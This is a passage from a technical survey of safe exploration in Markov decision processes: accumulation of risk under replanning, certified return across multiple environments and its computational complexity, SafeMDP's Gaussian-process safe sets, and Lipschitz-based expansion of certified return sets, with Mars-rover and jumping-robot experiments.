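Many decisions carry no such risk, for example when a rover crosses ground it already knows, so the actual total may be far lower. But if every step has the same limit, guaranteeing a total risk of at most 2 per cent over 15,000 steps would require a limit of about 1.3 in a million per step.

The published algorithm has a further weakness. Moldovan and Abbeel define safety relative to a home state $s_0$, but the algorithm resets $s_0$ to the agent's current state before each round of planning. Each plan therefore only has to preserve a way back to the state the agent was in when it made the plan.

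Suppose a robot descends a series of 35 ledges. It has a 98 per cent chance of being able to climb from each ledge back to the one above, independently of the others, and it learns whether it can only by trying. Each descent meets a safety level of 0.98 relative to the previous ledge when judged by the exact probabilities. At the bottom, the robot has only about an even chance of getting back to the top. Even if it is trapped there, staying put counts as perfectly safe under the algorithm, because safety is now measured by the robot's ability to return to the bottom.

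The stricter rule that Moldovan and Abbeel used in 2011 avoids this problem. If the return from each new state to the previous one is certain, the agent can retrace its whole route.

Keeping the original home fixed would stop the robot before the second ledge, since its probability of getting back from there to the top is only $0.98^2\approx0.96$. But risk would still accumulate if the robot could see on each landing whether it was able to climb back. Whenever it saw that it was, its return probability would rise to one, and it could take another 2 per cent risk.

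Replanning also has an advantage. If an agent followed the previous section's 0.95-safe policy that enters a trap at step 300, a new check after two steps would show that the policy no longer met the safety level, so the agent could change course long before reaching the trap.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study the same kind of accumulation in a known model. A shield is a program that overrules an agent's unsafe actions. In one of their examples, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and an action that leads to disaster, and the permitted probability of disaster is 0.5. Choosing the disastrous action in one state uses up the whole allowance, and choosing it in both makes disaster certain. Adding up the risk along the path the agent takes does not prevent this, because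 the total is 0.5 on either path.

Moldovan and Abbeel's planner has the same problem. A single plan has to divide the permitted risk among all the places the agent might reach, but once the agent arrives at one of them, its next plan can use the full allowance again. Similarly, Heck and colleagues prove that updating a safe shield after every step can allow unsafe policies, even if each updated shield is safe by itself. Their online method updates the shield only between runs.

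They also measured the difference in a power-management task with a permitted failure probability of 0.01. A shield that checked each step separately allowed every action a reward-seeking agent chose, and the agent failed with probability 0.479. The online shield, which accounts for all the policies it allows, kept the failure probability at 0.010 while permitting 79 per cent of the agent's choices.

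Controllers for continuous systems can accumulate risk in the same way. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021) explain in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* that a small chance of leaving the safe region at each moment can add up to a large one. Their controller looks only at the immediate future when it acts, but chooses actions that keep the long-term probability of safety from falling. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) instead limits the total risk up to any given time to a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with time. If the designer sets the growing part to zero, the fixed amount limits the total risk over the whole task.

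A guarantee can also cover an unlimited number of decisions if they all depend on the same uncertain assumption. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a probability of error, every state their agent ever visits is safe. The risk does not grow with each decision because all the certificates rely on one set of confidence bounds, and if those bounds hold, every certificate is correct.

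## One return policy for several environments, 2014 to 2025

All of an agent's decisions can depend on an uncertain fact, such as which of a few transition models is true. In 2014, Raskin and Sankur introduced the multiple-environment Markov decision process for planning under this kind of uncertainty. It has finitely many transition models, called environments, with the same states and actions. One environment is true throughout, but the agent does not know which, so it needs a single policy that reaches a target in all of them. If the target is home, the robustly reversible states are those from which some single policy reaches home with probability one in every environment.

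Raskin and Sankur's example is a medical treatment that has to work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. Van der Vegt and colleagues add two examples, a robot facing a fixed obstacle in an unknown position and a group of experts who each describe the dynamics differently.

### What the agent has ruled out

Let $J$ be the set of environments that could have produced everything the agent has seen so far. If action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, the set becomes

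$$J'=\{\,i\in J:\;P_i(s,a,s')>0\,\}.$$

An environment leaves $J$, the set of environments still possible, when it assigns probability zero to an observed transition. It can never return, because no later observation can make that transition possible in that environment. Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024) call this "monotonic information gain" in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*. $J$ always contains the true environment if the original list did, whereas a confidence set built from counts may exclude the true model by chance.

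What the agent should do depends on both $s$ and $J$, so the planner treats the pair $(s,J)$ as the state. Van der Vegt and colleagues show that a policy for certain return needs no memory beyond this pair. Tracking $J$ makes the model larger, since $m$ environments have $2^m-1$ non-empty subsets.

In the look room, the agent starts in the pair (room, {1, 2}), where neither door is safe. Each side state is possible in only one environment, so after looking, the agent returns to (room, {1}), where it can take the left door, or to (room, {2}), where it can take the right one.

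In the second-try room, the agent learns as much from trying the wrong door as from looking, because that door leads back into the room in only one of the environments. But a failed attempt does not always rule out an environment. In the *sticking-door* room, the door that leads home sticks and opens on one push in ten, while the other door is bolted. A push can fail in either environment, so $J$ remains {1, 2} until the agent is home. The agent can still return with certainty by alternating between the doors until one opens.

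### An algorithm for two environments

With two environments, any transition that is possible in only one of them reveals the truth. From then on the agent faces a single known model, and ordinary planning decides whether it can get home with certainty. The algorithm first replaces the outcome of every revealing transition with "success" or "failure" accordingly. The remaining steps are given here as in Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*:

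1. Keep only the states from which each environment, taken separately, allows certain return or success.
2. Among these, keep only the states from which the agent can be sure of staying among them, whichever environment is true. Forbid every action that might lead outside.
3. Repeat both steps on what is left until no more states drop out.

Every state that remains is robustly reversible. Each environment has a return policy that stays among the remaining states. The agent alternates between the two policies, following each for as many steps as there are states. Following the policy for the wrong environment does no harm, because the agent never leaves the remaining states. Each turn with the right policy has at least a fixed positive chance of success, so the agent gets home with probability one. Raskin and Sankur also give a memoryless version, in which the agent tosses a fair coin at every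 step to choose which policy to follow. The method takes polynomial time.

The original two-door room passes step 1, which tests only whether it is reversible under each model separately. Step 2 removes it because either door may lead to failure. The look room remains because looking has only successful outcomes. In the sticking-door room nothing is removed, and the alternating policy pushes one door for a while and then the other.

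### Any number of environments

With three or more environments, a transition may rule out some and leave several. Whether its outcome counts as a success then depends on a smaller problem of the same kind. The algorithm of van der Vegt and colleagues solves these problems recursively. To find the good states for a set of environments $J$, it takes each transition that would shrink $J$ to a smaller set $J'$, solves the problem for $J'$, and marks the outcome as good or bad. The remaining problem, in which $J$ does not change, can be solved in polynomial time.

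Each level of the recursion removes at least one environment, so there are never more levels than environments. The program keeps only one problem per level in memory, so its memory use grows polynomially. But it may solve the same subproblem many times, and its running time can grow exponentially. Chatterjee and colleagues instead store the answer for each set of environments, which leaves at most $2^m$ subproblems, or about a million for 20 environments. If the number of environments is fixed, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model, as Suilen and colleagues also show.

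Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that deciding certain return is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any other problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

The list of environments can be much shorter than the list of models. Whether return is certain depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, so Chatterjee and colleagues keep one environment for each pattern of possible transitions and drop the rest. This also works for infinite sets of plausible models, because finitely many states and actions allow only finitely many patterns. If an unknown friction coefficient affects how often a robot slips but not where it can end up, all values of the coefficient count as one environment.

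### Why the problem is hard

The hardness proof translates a two-player logic game into the problem of returning home. The game uses a formula made of clauses, like the 3SAT formulas of 2012, but the agent and an opponent take turns setting the variables. Deciding whether the agent can make every clause true, whatever the opponent does, is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

In the translation, each variable is a stage of the journey. The agent sets its own variables to "true" or "false", and a fair coin sets the opponent's. There is one environment for each clause. In environment $i$, the agent gets home as soon as one of the alternatives in clause $i$ comes true, and it ends in a trap if it passes the last stage before any of them does. The agent is certain to return in every environment exactly when every clause comes true however the coins land, so it can guarantee return exactly when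 it can win the game.

Van der Vegt and colleagues give the example

$$(x\lor y)\;\land\;(\lnot x\lor\lnot y),$$

where the coin sets $x$ and the agent then sets $y$. The agent wins by giving $y$ the opposite value. If $x$ comes out true and the agent is still travelling, it must be in the second environment, so it makes $y$ false. A memoryless agent does not know how $x$ came out. The best it can do is set $y$ at random, which gets it home with probability 3/4 in either environment.

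Moldovan and Abbeel's proof needed a model for every assignment of truth values. Here the number of models equals the number of clauses, so the problem is hard even when the list of models is short enough to write down.

If the agent sets all the variables itself, it has nothing to remember, and the question becomes whether the formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, so finding a memoryless return policy is NP-hard. A computer can also quickly check a proposed memoryless policy in each environment separately, so van der Vegt and colleagues conclude that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-complete. Memoryless policies are thus probably easier to search for, but a planner that considers only these will reject the look room.

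### How much the agent has to remember

Even when a return policy exists, it may be too large to write down. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe a family of problems with $2n$ environments and about $4n$ states in which every policy that is certain to return needs at least $2^n$ memory states.

The journey has two parts. In the first, the agent passes $n$ forks, where it cannot choose whether to go left or right. For each fork, there is one environment in which the agent always goes left there and another in which it always goes right. In all the other environments, the two directions are equally likely at that fork. Either direction therefore rules out exactly one environment. After $n$ forks, $n$ of the $2n$ environments remain, and there are $2^n$ possible sets of remaining environments.

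In the second part, the agent has $n$ attempts to name the true environment. It succeeds if it names the $n$ environments that remain. If it has forgotten anything about the forks, it will confuse two sets of remaining environments and leave out one that might be the true one. With $n=10$, there are 20 environments and about 40 states, but the policy needs 1,024 memory states.

Instead of storing such a policy in advance, the agent can keep track of $J$, which takes one bit per environment, and compute each action when it is needed. The difficulty is then computing time rather than memory.

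### How the algorithm performs

Van der Vegt and colleagues' program, PAGE, builds only part of the enlarged model. It treats every unexplored pair $(s,J)$ first as a trap and then as a success. A state that is good under the first assumption is certainly good, and one that is bad under the second is certainly bad. If neither applies, the program explores further. It also saves work because a return policy for one set of environments works for all its subsets.

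To speed up the search, PAGE plans against an opponent who can pick a different environment from $J$ at every step. Any policy that beats this opponent is valid, but the program can miss valid policies when the environments contain loops. In the sticking-door room, for instance, the opponent can make whichever door the agent pushes stick, and $J$ never shrinks.

The researchers compared PAGE with two older programs for partially observable MDPs, or POMDPs, in which the agent does not see the whole state. Treating the environment's identity as a hidden part of the state turns a multiple-environment problem into a POMDP. One of the older programs tracks what the agent could believe, and the other uses a logic solver to look for small policies. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory. The table shows four of the solvable problems, with times in seconds for the faster of PAGE's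 two main settings.

| Problem | Environments | States | PAGE | Belief tracking | Logic solver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross a grid with one hidden hole | 199 | 474 | 6 | out of memory | out of time |
| Cross a road with one car | 99 | 4,000 | 6 | out of time | out of time |
| Catch a figure that reacts to each move | 256 | 14,641 | 65 | 16 | out of time |
| The family with $n$ forks, $n=12$ | 24 | 51 | failed | out of memory | out of time |

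PAGE was faster in most comparisons, but its performance depended heavily on the order in which it explored. It solved the grid problem in six seconds when it started with the smallest sets $J$, and ran out of memory when it started with the largest. The number of environments predicted difficulty poorly. PAGE could handle 256 environments, yet it failed on a problem with 24 environments and 51 states, in which the agent can arrive at the last stage with any of 4,096 sets.

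### Telling environments apart by frequencies

So far the agent has learned only from transitions that some environment makes impossible. Chatterjee and colleagues use two card games to show how this differs from learning by frequency. In the first, one card is missing from a deck of 52. The player may draw a card, look at it and shuffle it back as often as she likes before she names the missing card. Once she has seen 51 different cards, she can be certain which one is missing, because each new card rules out one environment. In the second, someone has added a duplicate of one card, which she has to name. Every draw is possible in every environment, so she can only name the card she has seen most often. She is more likely to be right the longer she draws, but she can never be certain.

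We can put the same kind of evidence into the original two-door room. Suppose there is a coin in the room that lands heads with probability 0.6 in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2, and the agent may toss it as often as it likes before choosing a door. It tosses the coin $n$ times, for an odd number $n$, and takes the left door if most of the tosses were heads. To choose wrongly, it has to see a frequency of heads at least 0.1 away from the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, gives

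$$\Pr(\text{wrong door})\;\le\;e^{-2n(0.1)^2}=e^{-0.02\,n}.$$

The bound falls to 0.01 when $n=\ln(100)/0.02\approx230.3$, so 231 tosses are enough. Lowering it to one in a million takes 691. The actual probability of error is smaller than the bound, only about 0.001 after 231 tosses. Raskin and Sankur show that for two probabilities that differ by $d$, the agent needs $2\ln(1/\varepsilon)/d^2$ samples to lower the bound to $\varepsilon$. For a coin with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a bound of 0.01 would take about 23,000 tosses.

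As with the unreliable look, $G$ is 1 but no policy attains it, because any finite sequence of heads and tails can occur in both models. The room is therefore not robustly reversible.

Near-certain return can also depend on waiting. Suppose that in model 1 the left door leads home but opens with probability only 0.1 on each push, and the right door leads to a trap. In model 2 the left door is bolted and the right door leads home. The agent pushes the left door up to 44 times, then takes the right door if the left has not opened. It always gets home in model 2, and in model 1 it fails only if all 44 pushes fail, which has a probability of about 0.0097. More pushes would reduce this probability, but never to zero.

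Frequencies are reliable evidence only if the listed probabilities are accurate, which is a reason to reject a room even over a one-in-a-million error. If the coin in model 1 lands heads with probability 0.45 instead of 0.6, more tosses make the agent more likely to choose the trap. The evidence from an impossible transition depends only on which probabilities are zero.

### Near-certain and graded guarantees

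In 2014, Raskin and Sankur showed how to decide in polynomial time whether near-certain return is possible with two environments. Chatterjee and colleagues extended this to any number of environments in 2025. Their algorithm looks for regions where the agent can stay indefinitely in every environment, and where some transition has different probabilities in different environments. By sampling that transition repeatedly, the agent can learn which of two groups contains the true environment, with as small a chance of error as it wants. Near-certain return is possible from such a region exactly if it is possible for each group separately, so the algorithm can split the problem into two smaller ones.

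The algorithm also covers waiting of the kind that works with the sticking door. The agent follows a policy that would eventually get it home in one environment and does no harm in the others. If it is not home after a long time, it discards that environment. With many environments, it is hard to find an order in which the agent can safely discard them.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding near-certain return is PSPACE-complete, like deciding certain return, and takes polynomial time when the number of environments is fixed. A deterministic policy is sufficient for both problems, although it may need exponential memory.

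Guarantees of return with probability below one are harder to compute, and the agent may have to randomise, as in the original room. Raskin and Sankur show that deciding whether some policy reaches given return probabilities is NP-hard even for two environments without loops, so Chatterjee and colleagues approximate the answer. Given a threshold $\alpha$ and a margin $\varepsilon$, their procedure must answer "yes" if some policy guarantees at least $\alpha$ and "no" if every policy falls below $\alpha-\varepsilon$ in some environment. Either answer is acceptable in between. The procedure proves that the problem is solvable, but it may need doubly exponential memory, which makes it impractical.

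Bordais and Raskin reduced this to exponential memory in 2026. Their algorithm starts from a belief over the environments and updates it after every informative transition. After enough of these, the belief in at least one environment is very likely to be close to zero. The algorithm then drops that environment and continues with the rest. This changes the best average return probability by at most the remaining belief in the dropped environment. To find the worst-case guarantee, the algorithm repeats the calculation for a fine grid of starting beliefs and takes the lowest result.

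The next table compares these results with those for POMDPs, where the hidden part of the state can change.

| Return required in every environment | Fixed number of environments | Any number | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible (probability above zero) | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Certain | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | exponential time |
| As near to certain as desired | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
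| At least a given probability | NP-hard from two on | approximable in exponential memory | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means no algorithm can answer every case. The problem is easier with multiple environments because the hidden fact stays fixed, so the agent never loses what it learns about it.

Suilen and colleagues point out why the first row is easy. If each environment has a policy with some chance of return, the agent can pick one of these policies at random. With $m$ environments, it picks the right one with probability $1/m$, so the guaranteed return probability $G$ is at least $I/m$, where $I$ is the informed return probability. The bound is exact in the original room, where $I=1$ and $G=1/2$.

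Other researchers have combined the two kinds of hidden information, so the agent knows neither the environment nor the whole state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) shows that the best policy may then have to randomise, for the same reason as in the two-door room. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes that uncertainty about the transition model is equivalent in this setting to uncertainty about the starting state, and uses the latter because it is simpler.

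### Compared with rectangular sets

Certain return is easier to decide for a rectangular set, because the planner does not have to track what the agent has learned. Raskin and Sankur criticise the independence assumption behind such sets because it ignores the information in the agent's history and tends to give "overly pessimistic" guarantees.

The grid with a hidden hole shows how much can be lost in a rectangular extension. In the original problem, the robot knows that there is one hole, and it senses danger when it is one square away. In the rectangular extension, each square may be a hole independently of the others, so the set includes a grid in which every uncertain square is a hole. The warnings are also independent of the holes, so they give the robot no information. If every route passes through uncertain squares, no policy can guarantee a crossing in the extension, whereas PAGE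 found a policy for the original problem that works for all 199 positions.

A certificate for the rectangular extension also holds for the original list, so a planner can run the fast test first and use the slower algorithm only on states that fail it.

The exact method gives better guarantees only if the true environment is on the list and doesn't change. If someone rearranges the doors of the look room after the agent has looked, the agent takes the door that used to lead home, because it has permanently ruled out the environment it is now in.

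## Growing a set of states with certified return, from 2016

When nobody can list the possible environments in advance, the agent can judge unvisited states by assuming that similar states behave alike, so that a measurement in one state limits what can be true of those nearby. The agent starts from a small home set and adds states to its certified return set as measurements accumulate. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm that takes this approach.

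In SafeMDP, the agent knows the transition model, which is deterministic, but not which states it may enter. Each state $s$ has a safety value $r(s)$, which must not fall below a threshold $h$, and the agent can take noisy measurements of this value only where it is allowed to go. In the terms used so far, we can count every state below the threshold as a trap, so the plausible models have the same transitions and differ only in which states are traps.

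### Safe, reachable and returnable

The agent knows a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast safety can change with distance: $|r(s)-r(s')|\le L\,d(s,s')$. It also keeps a confidence interval for each state's safety value. The intervals come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which nearby states tend to have similar values. SafeMDP intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the lower bound $l_t(s)$ never falls.

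Let $\hat S_{t-1}$ be the certified return set before measurement $t$. A state enters the next set, $\hat S_t$, if it meets three conditions:

1. It is safe. The state belongs to the pessimistic safe set $S_t$, which contains every $s$ with $l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$ for some $s'$ in $\hat S_{t-1}$.
2. It is reachable. The state is already in $\hat S_{t-1}$, or one action leads to it from there.
3. It is returnable. From the state, the agent can get back to $\hat S_{t-1}$ without leaving $S_t$.

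To find the returnable states, we start with $R_0=\hat S_{t-1}$ and repeatedly add the states of $S_t$ that are one action away:

$$R_{n+1}=R_n\cup\{\,s\in S_t:\ f(s,a)\in R_n\ \text{for some action } a\,\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state to which action $a$ leads. With finitely many states, this stops after at most as many rounds as there are states. Since every new state has a way back to the previous set, and that set to the one before, the agent can always get back to where it began. The home set therefore stays fixed, unlike in Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm.

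Suppose home, a terrace, a pit and a ramp are, in that order, the corners of a square with sides of one metre. The robot can walk between home and the terrace, drop from the terrace into the pit, walk from the pit to the ramp, and go from the ramp to home. No other moves exist. Let $h=0$ and $L=1$ per metre, with lower bounds on the safety value of 0.8 at home and 1.2 on the terrace. The pit's safety value is at least $1.2-1=0.2$, so it is safe to stand in. But the only way out is the ramp, whose best lower bound is $0.8-1=-0.2$, so the robot stays out of the pit. If further measurements at home raise the lower bound there to 1.1, the ramp's bound becomes 0.1, and the pit meets all three conditions. The ramp joins the certified set one round later, because until the pit is certified, no certified state leads to the ramp.

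One worst case covers all the plausible safety functions. If the agent knows only its intervals and $L$, the lowest values that these permit are

$$\underline r(s)=\max_{s'}\,\big[\,l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\,\big],$$

and $\underline r$ obeys the same intervals and the same constant. So a single plausible model contains every possible trap at once, and a route home that works there works in all the others. As with closed rectangular sets, a state that is reversible model by model is also robustly reversible. An ordinary graph search is enough to find the way back, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel had to solve a linear program at every step.

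### Where growth stops

SafeMDP also has a rule for where to measure. An expander is a certified state whose value, if it equaled its upper bound, would let the agent add at least one new state to $S_t$. The agent takes the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval and measures there. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and its exploration is complete up to $\varepsilon$. This means that, after a finite number of measurements, the agent has certified every state it could add by repeating the three conditions with safety values known to within $\varepsilon$, and no state it could not add with exact values. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the bound on the number of measurements grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

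Exploration that is "complete" in this sense can still miss safe states that have a way home. Suppose $h=0$, $L=1$ per metre, and neighbouring states are one metre apart. The agent cannot use a state with a true value of 0.9 to certify the next one, however often it measures that state, because $0.9-1$ is below zero. If a ring of such states surrounds home, the certified set never grows past it, even if every state beyond the ring is safe.

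### A second test on Mars

The 2016 experiment used a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares, with a crater in one corner and a steep hill in another. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The researchers set the safety threshold at 25 degrees, which allows a rise of about 47 cm between neighbouring squares instead of 58 cm. Because safety depends on the direction of travel, they added a state for each action, with its own safety value.

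They ran each method for 525 iterations or until the rover first attempted an unsafe move.

| Exploration method | Checks slopes | Checks return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | yes | yes | explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area |
| SafeMDP without expanders | yes | yes | stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No return condition | yes | no | soon had no safe path to its next target |
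| No slope condition | no | yes | crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | no | no | attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The rover without a return condition got stuck even though it obeyed the slope limit on every move. The rover without a slope condition checked for a way back, but it used a map that treated every square as passable, so the check excluded nothing.

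The experiment covered only one site, and its settings were much less conservative than the theorem's. The confidence intervals extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations on either side of the estimate. With $\delta=0.05$, the theorem's formula for $\beta_t$ includes a term of about 8,000 times $\gamma_1$ at the first measurement, where $\gamma_1$ is the most information that one measurement can provide about the safety values. The researchers instead fixed $\beta_t$ at 2. By their formula, the intervals then extend only 1.41 standard deviations, and under the belief about 8 per cent of true values lie below the lower bound. They also certified moves directly from these intervals, without using $L$. The five-degree margin in the threshold compensates for some of this. The result shows that the return condition matters in practice, but it does not test the 95 or 99 per cent guarantee that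 the theorem could provide.

### A cheaper estimator, 2026

The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a rover with a small computer. In 2026, Murali and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance $\lambda$ of a state. Each new measurement changes only a few running totals for nearby states, so the update time doesn't grow with the amount of data. They keep the known deterministic moves, the known Lipschitz constant, the safe starting set, and the reachability and returnability operators. They add an unknown reward, which the agent learns to collect after it finishes exploring for safety.

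The estimator that takes less computation needs more measurements. States up to $\lambda$ away may have safety values that differ by $L\lambda$, so the interval always extends at least $L\lambda$ on either side of the estimate. With the paper's settings for a grid of 400 states ($L=0.08$, $\lambda=1$, a noise level of 0.04 and an error probability of 0.05), the interval extends about 0.33 on either side after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, with a limit of 0.08. The lower bound can therefore stay up to 0.16 below the true value however many measurements are taken, so some safe states are never certified.

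On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, the new method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe state. An earlier Gaussian-process method that also learns rewards took 10.73 seconds and entered one. This time saving is more reliable than the difference in certified states that Murali and colleagues report, 1,979 against 674. The grid has only 1,600 cells, one-sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct safe cells. The older method also stops enlarging its set early, once its best plan leads back into states it has already certified.

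*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP's conditions to moves with random outcomes, but the agent still knows the probability of each outcome.

### When the agent does not know where its actions lead

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, removed the assumption that the agent knows in advance where its actions lead. Each action still has one fixed outcome in each state, but the agent learns this outcome only by trying the action. A state counts as safe if the agent can get from it back to the home set, so there is no separate safety value.

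Instead of a transition model, the agent has two Lipschitz constants. If it takes the same action in two states a distance $d$ apart, the outcomes are at most $L_s d$ apart. If it takes two actions a distance $d$ apart in the same state, the outcomes are at most $L_a d$ apart. Suppose the agent has seen action $a'$ lead from $s'$ to $s''$. By the triangle inequality, the outcome of an untried action $a$ in state $s$ is within $L_s d(s,s')+L_a d(a,a')$ of $s''$. Every observation gives such a ball, and the true outcome lies in all of them:

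$$F(s,a)=\bigcap_{(s',a',s'')\in D}\{\,x:\ d(x,s'')\le L_s\,d(s,s')+L_a\,d(a,a')\,\},$$

where $D$ is the set of observed transitions. New observations can only make the outcome set $F(s,a)$ smaller.

In one dimension the balls are intervals. Let $L_s=1.2$, and suppose action 1 has taken the agent from 0 to 1, so $f(0,1)=1$. From 0.5, the same action must end within $1.2\times0.5=0.6$ of 1, so $f(0.5,1)$ is between 0.4 and 1.6. If the agent has also seen $f(0.8,1)=1.5$, the outcome from 0.5 must also be within $1.2\times0.3=0.36$ of 1.5, which narrows the range to 1.14 to 1.6.

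### The expansion rule

Let $S$ be a set of states from which the agent can certainly return. The expansion rule adds every state in which some action has all its possible outcomes in $S$:

$$E(S)=S\cup\{\,s:\ F(s,a)\subseteq S\ \text{for some action } a\,\}.$$

Return is also certain from every state in $E(S)$. This already holds for states in $S$. For any new state $s$, there is an action $a$ with $F(s,a)\subseteq S$. The agent may not know where $a$ leads, but the outcome is in $F(s,a)$ and therefore in $S$, where return is certain. The same instructions work for every transition function that fits the observations and the two constants, so $s$ is robustly reversible, and the proof involves no error probability.

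The agent applies the rule until the set stops changing. For example, let home be the interval from 0 to 3, and again let $L_s=1.2$ and $f(0,1)=1$. From a state at distance $x$ to the left of 0, action 1 takes the agent to a state between $1-1.2x$ and $1+1.2x$.

- In the first round, both ends must lie in home, which holds for $x$ up to 0.83. The certified return set now starts at −0.83.
- In the second round, the lower end only has to be above −0.83, which allows $x$ up to 1.53.
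- In the third round, the upper end becomes the obstacle, since for $x$ above 1.67 the action might overshoot 3. Growth stops at −1.67.

A single observation has thus certified return from anywhere within 1.67 of home on that side, in at most three moves.

This rule is stricter than the one in the graph algorithm of Asadi and colleagues, which required only that one outcome of an action be closer to home, as long as the others did no harm. That is enough when an action's outcome is random, because the agent can repeat the action until the good outcome occurs. A deterministic action that fails once in a state will fail there every time, so here every possible outcome has to be in the certified set.

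The rule also misses some robustly reversible states because it ignores what the agent would learn on the way back. In the second-try room, either door might lead back into the room, so neither is guaranteed to lead home. The rule therefore rejects the room, although the agent can always get home by trying the other door if the first one fails.

### Choosing which action to try

An action is safe to try if all its possible outcomes are in the certified return set. At each stage, the agent uses actions with known outcomes to reach some state $s$, then tries one action $a$ whose outcome it does not know. The agent learns nothing by repeating a known action, because the environment is deterministic.

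The obvious way to choose $s$ and $a$ is to maximise the number of states that the agent expects to certify as a result. Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the expected reduction in uncertainty about all actions in all states:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\ \sum_{s',a'}\Big(|F(s',a')|-|F_x(s',a')|\Big),\qquad U=F(s,a).$$

$F_x$ stands for the outcome sets that would result if the agent saw $a$ lead to $x$. The formula treats all possible outcomes as equally likely. This assumption affects only how fast the agent learns, since the agent tries only actions that are safe whatever their outcome. The agent divides $\Delta$ by the number of moves in the trip, including the last one, so that it does not cross the whole certified set for a small gain.

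### Muddy Jumper and Hilly Jumper

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that jump along a line. For each robot, they compared it with the greedy explorer that maximises immediate growth, random choice among the safe actions, and random choice among all actions.

In Muddy Jumper, the ground is firm within 3 units of the centre, and this region is home. The robot can jump up to 12 units on firm ground. Beyond it, mud shortens jumps more and more until, 9 units from the centre, the robot cannot move. With the line sampled at intervals of 0.2, the largest possible safe set runs from −8.8 to 8.8.

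The correct constant here is $L_s=3$, which is just large enough at the edge of the mud. From 8.6, the longest jump back takes the robot to 7.8. The same jump from 8.8 must then end within $3\times0.2=0.6$ of 7.8, between 7.2 and 8.4, so the robot can certify 8.8 without having been there. If it goes to 8.8 and jumps back, it lands at 8.4. The same jump from 9.0 must then end between 7.8 and 9.0. That range includes 9.0, so the robot might not move, and in fact it would not.

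The robot that chose among all actions reduced its uncertainty quickly by making very long jumps, but it got stuck in the mud after only a few. Of the other methods, the one that reduced uncertainty enlarged the safe set most efficiently. The greedy explorer did well at first but later fell behind even random choice among safe actions.

In Hilly Jumper, the robot can move at most 0.3 units per jump under its own power, and the slope adds to or subtracts from this. The ground slopes inwards near the centre but outwards beyond 5.2 units, where it eventually becomes too steep for the robot to climb back. Home runs from −1.2 to 1.2, and the largest possible safe set from −6.6 to 6.6. No method reached this maximum within 600 actions, although reducing uncertainty again worked best. Choosing randomly among all actions did not strand the robot here, because small jumps against an inward slope rarely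 take it far.

The greedy explorer extended its set to 6.2 on one side, but on the other side the set still ended at 1.7 after 2,000 actions. From the 220th action on, it stayed between 6.1 and 6.2 from the centre. Its rule sends it to the nearest edge of the certified set whenever it expects no immediate growth, so it kept returning to an edge it could not move. It also kept landing in states where it had tried no actions. There it could not be certain what any action would do, so it could not plan a trip to the other side and compared only single moves.

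An explorer that reduces uncertainty tends to leave an edge once it has tried the useful actions nearby, because $\Delta$ is then small there and larger elsewhere. It also assigns value to observations that certify nothing by themselves but narrow the outcome sets enough for later observations to certify new states.

The limit at 6.2 is consistent with the 0.1 spacing of the sampled states. With the paper's value of $L_s=1.4$, an observation in one state leaves the outcome in the next uncertain by 0.14 either way. A full-power jump back therefore has to gain at least 0.14 for the agent to certify the next state outwards. It gains about 0.147 from 6.1 but only about 0.124 from 6.2, so the agent can certify 6.2 from an observation at 6.1 but cannot certify 6.3 from one at 6.2. A finer spacing would move this limit outwards but would require more computation.

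### What the guarantee depends on

The certificates hold only if the two assumed Lipschitz constants are at least as large as the true ones. If the agent in the one-dimensional example assumed $L_s=0.6$ when the true value was 1.2, it would expect $f(0.5,1)$ to be between 0.7 and 1.3, but the action might take it to 1.6. If 1.6 were a trap, the agent might enter it despite having a certificate that looked valid.

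Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, explain why the agent needs an assumption of this kind. Once it has certified everything its current model allows, it can expand the certified region only by ruling out outcomes for states and actions outside it. All its data come from inside the region, so it needs an assumption that connects those data to what happens outside. They define safety as never breaking a constraint, so a state from which the agent can circle forever without harm counts as safe even if the agent cannot return. But their agent also explores unknown deterministic dynamics with a Lipschitz constant, and choosing that constant presents the same difficulty.

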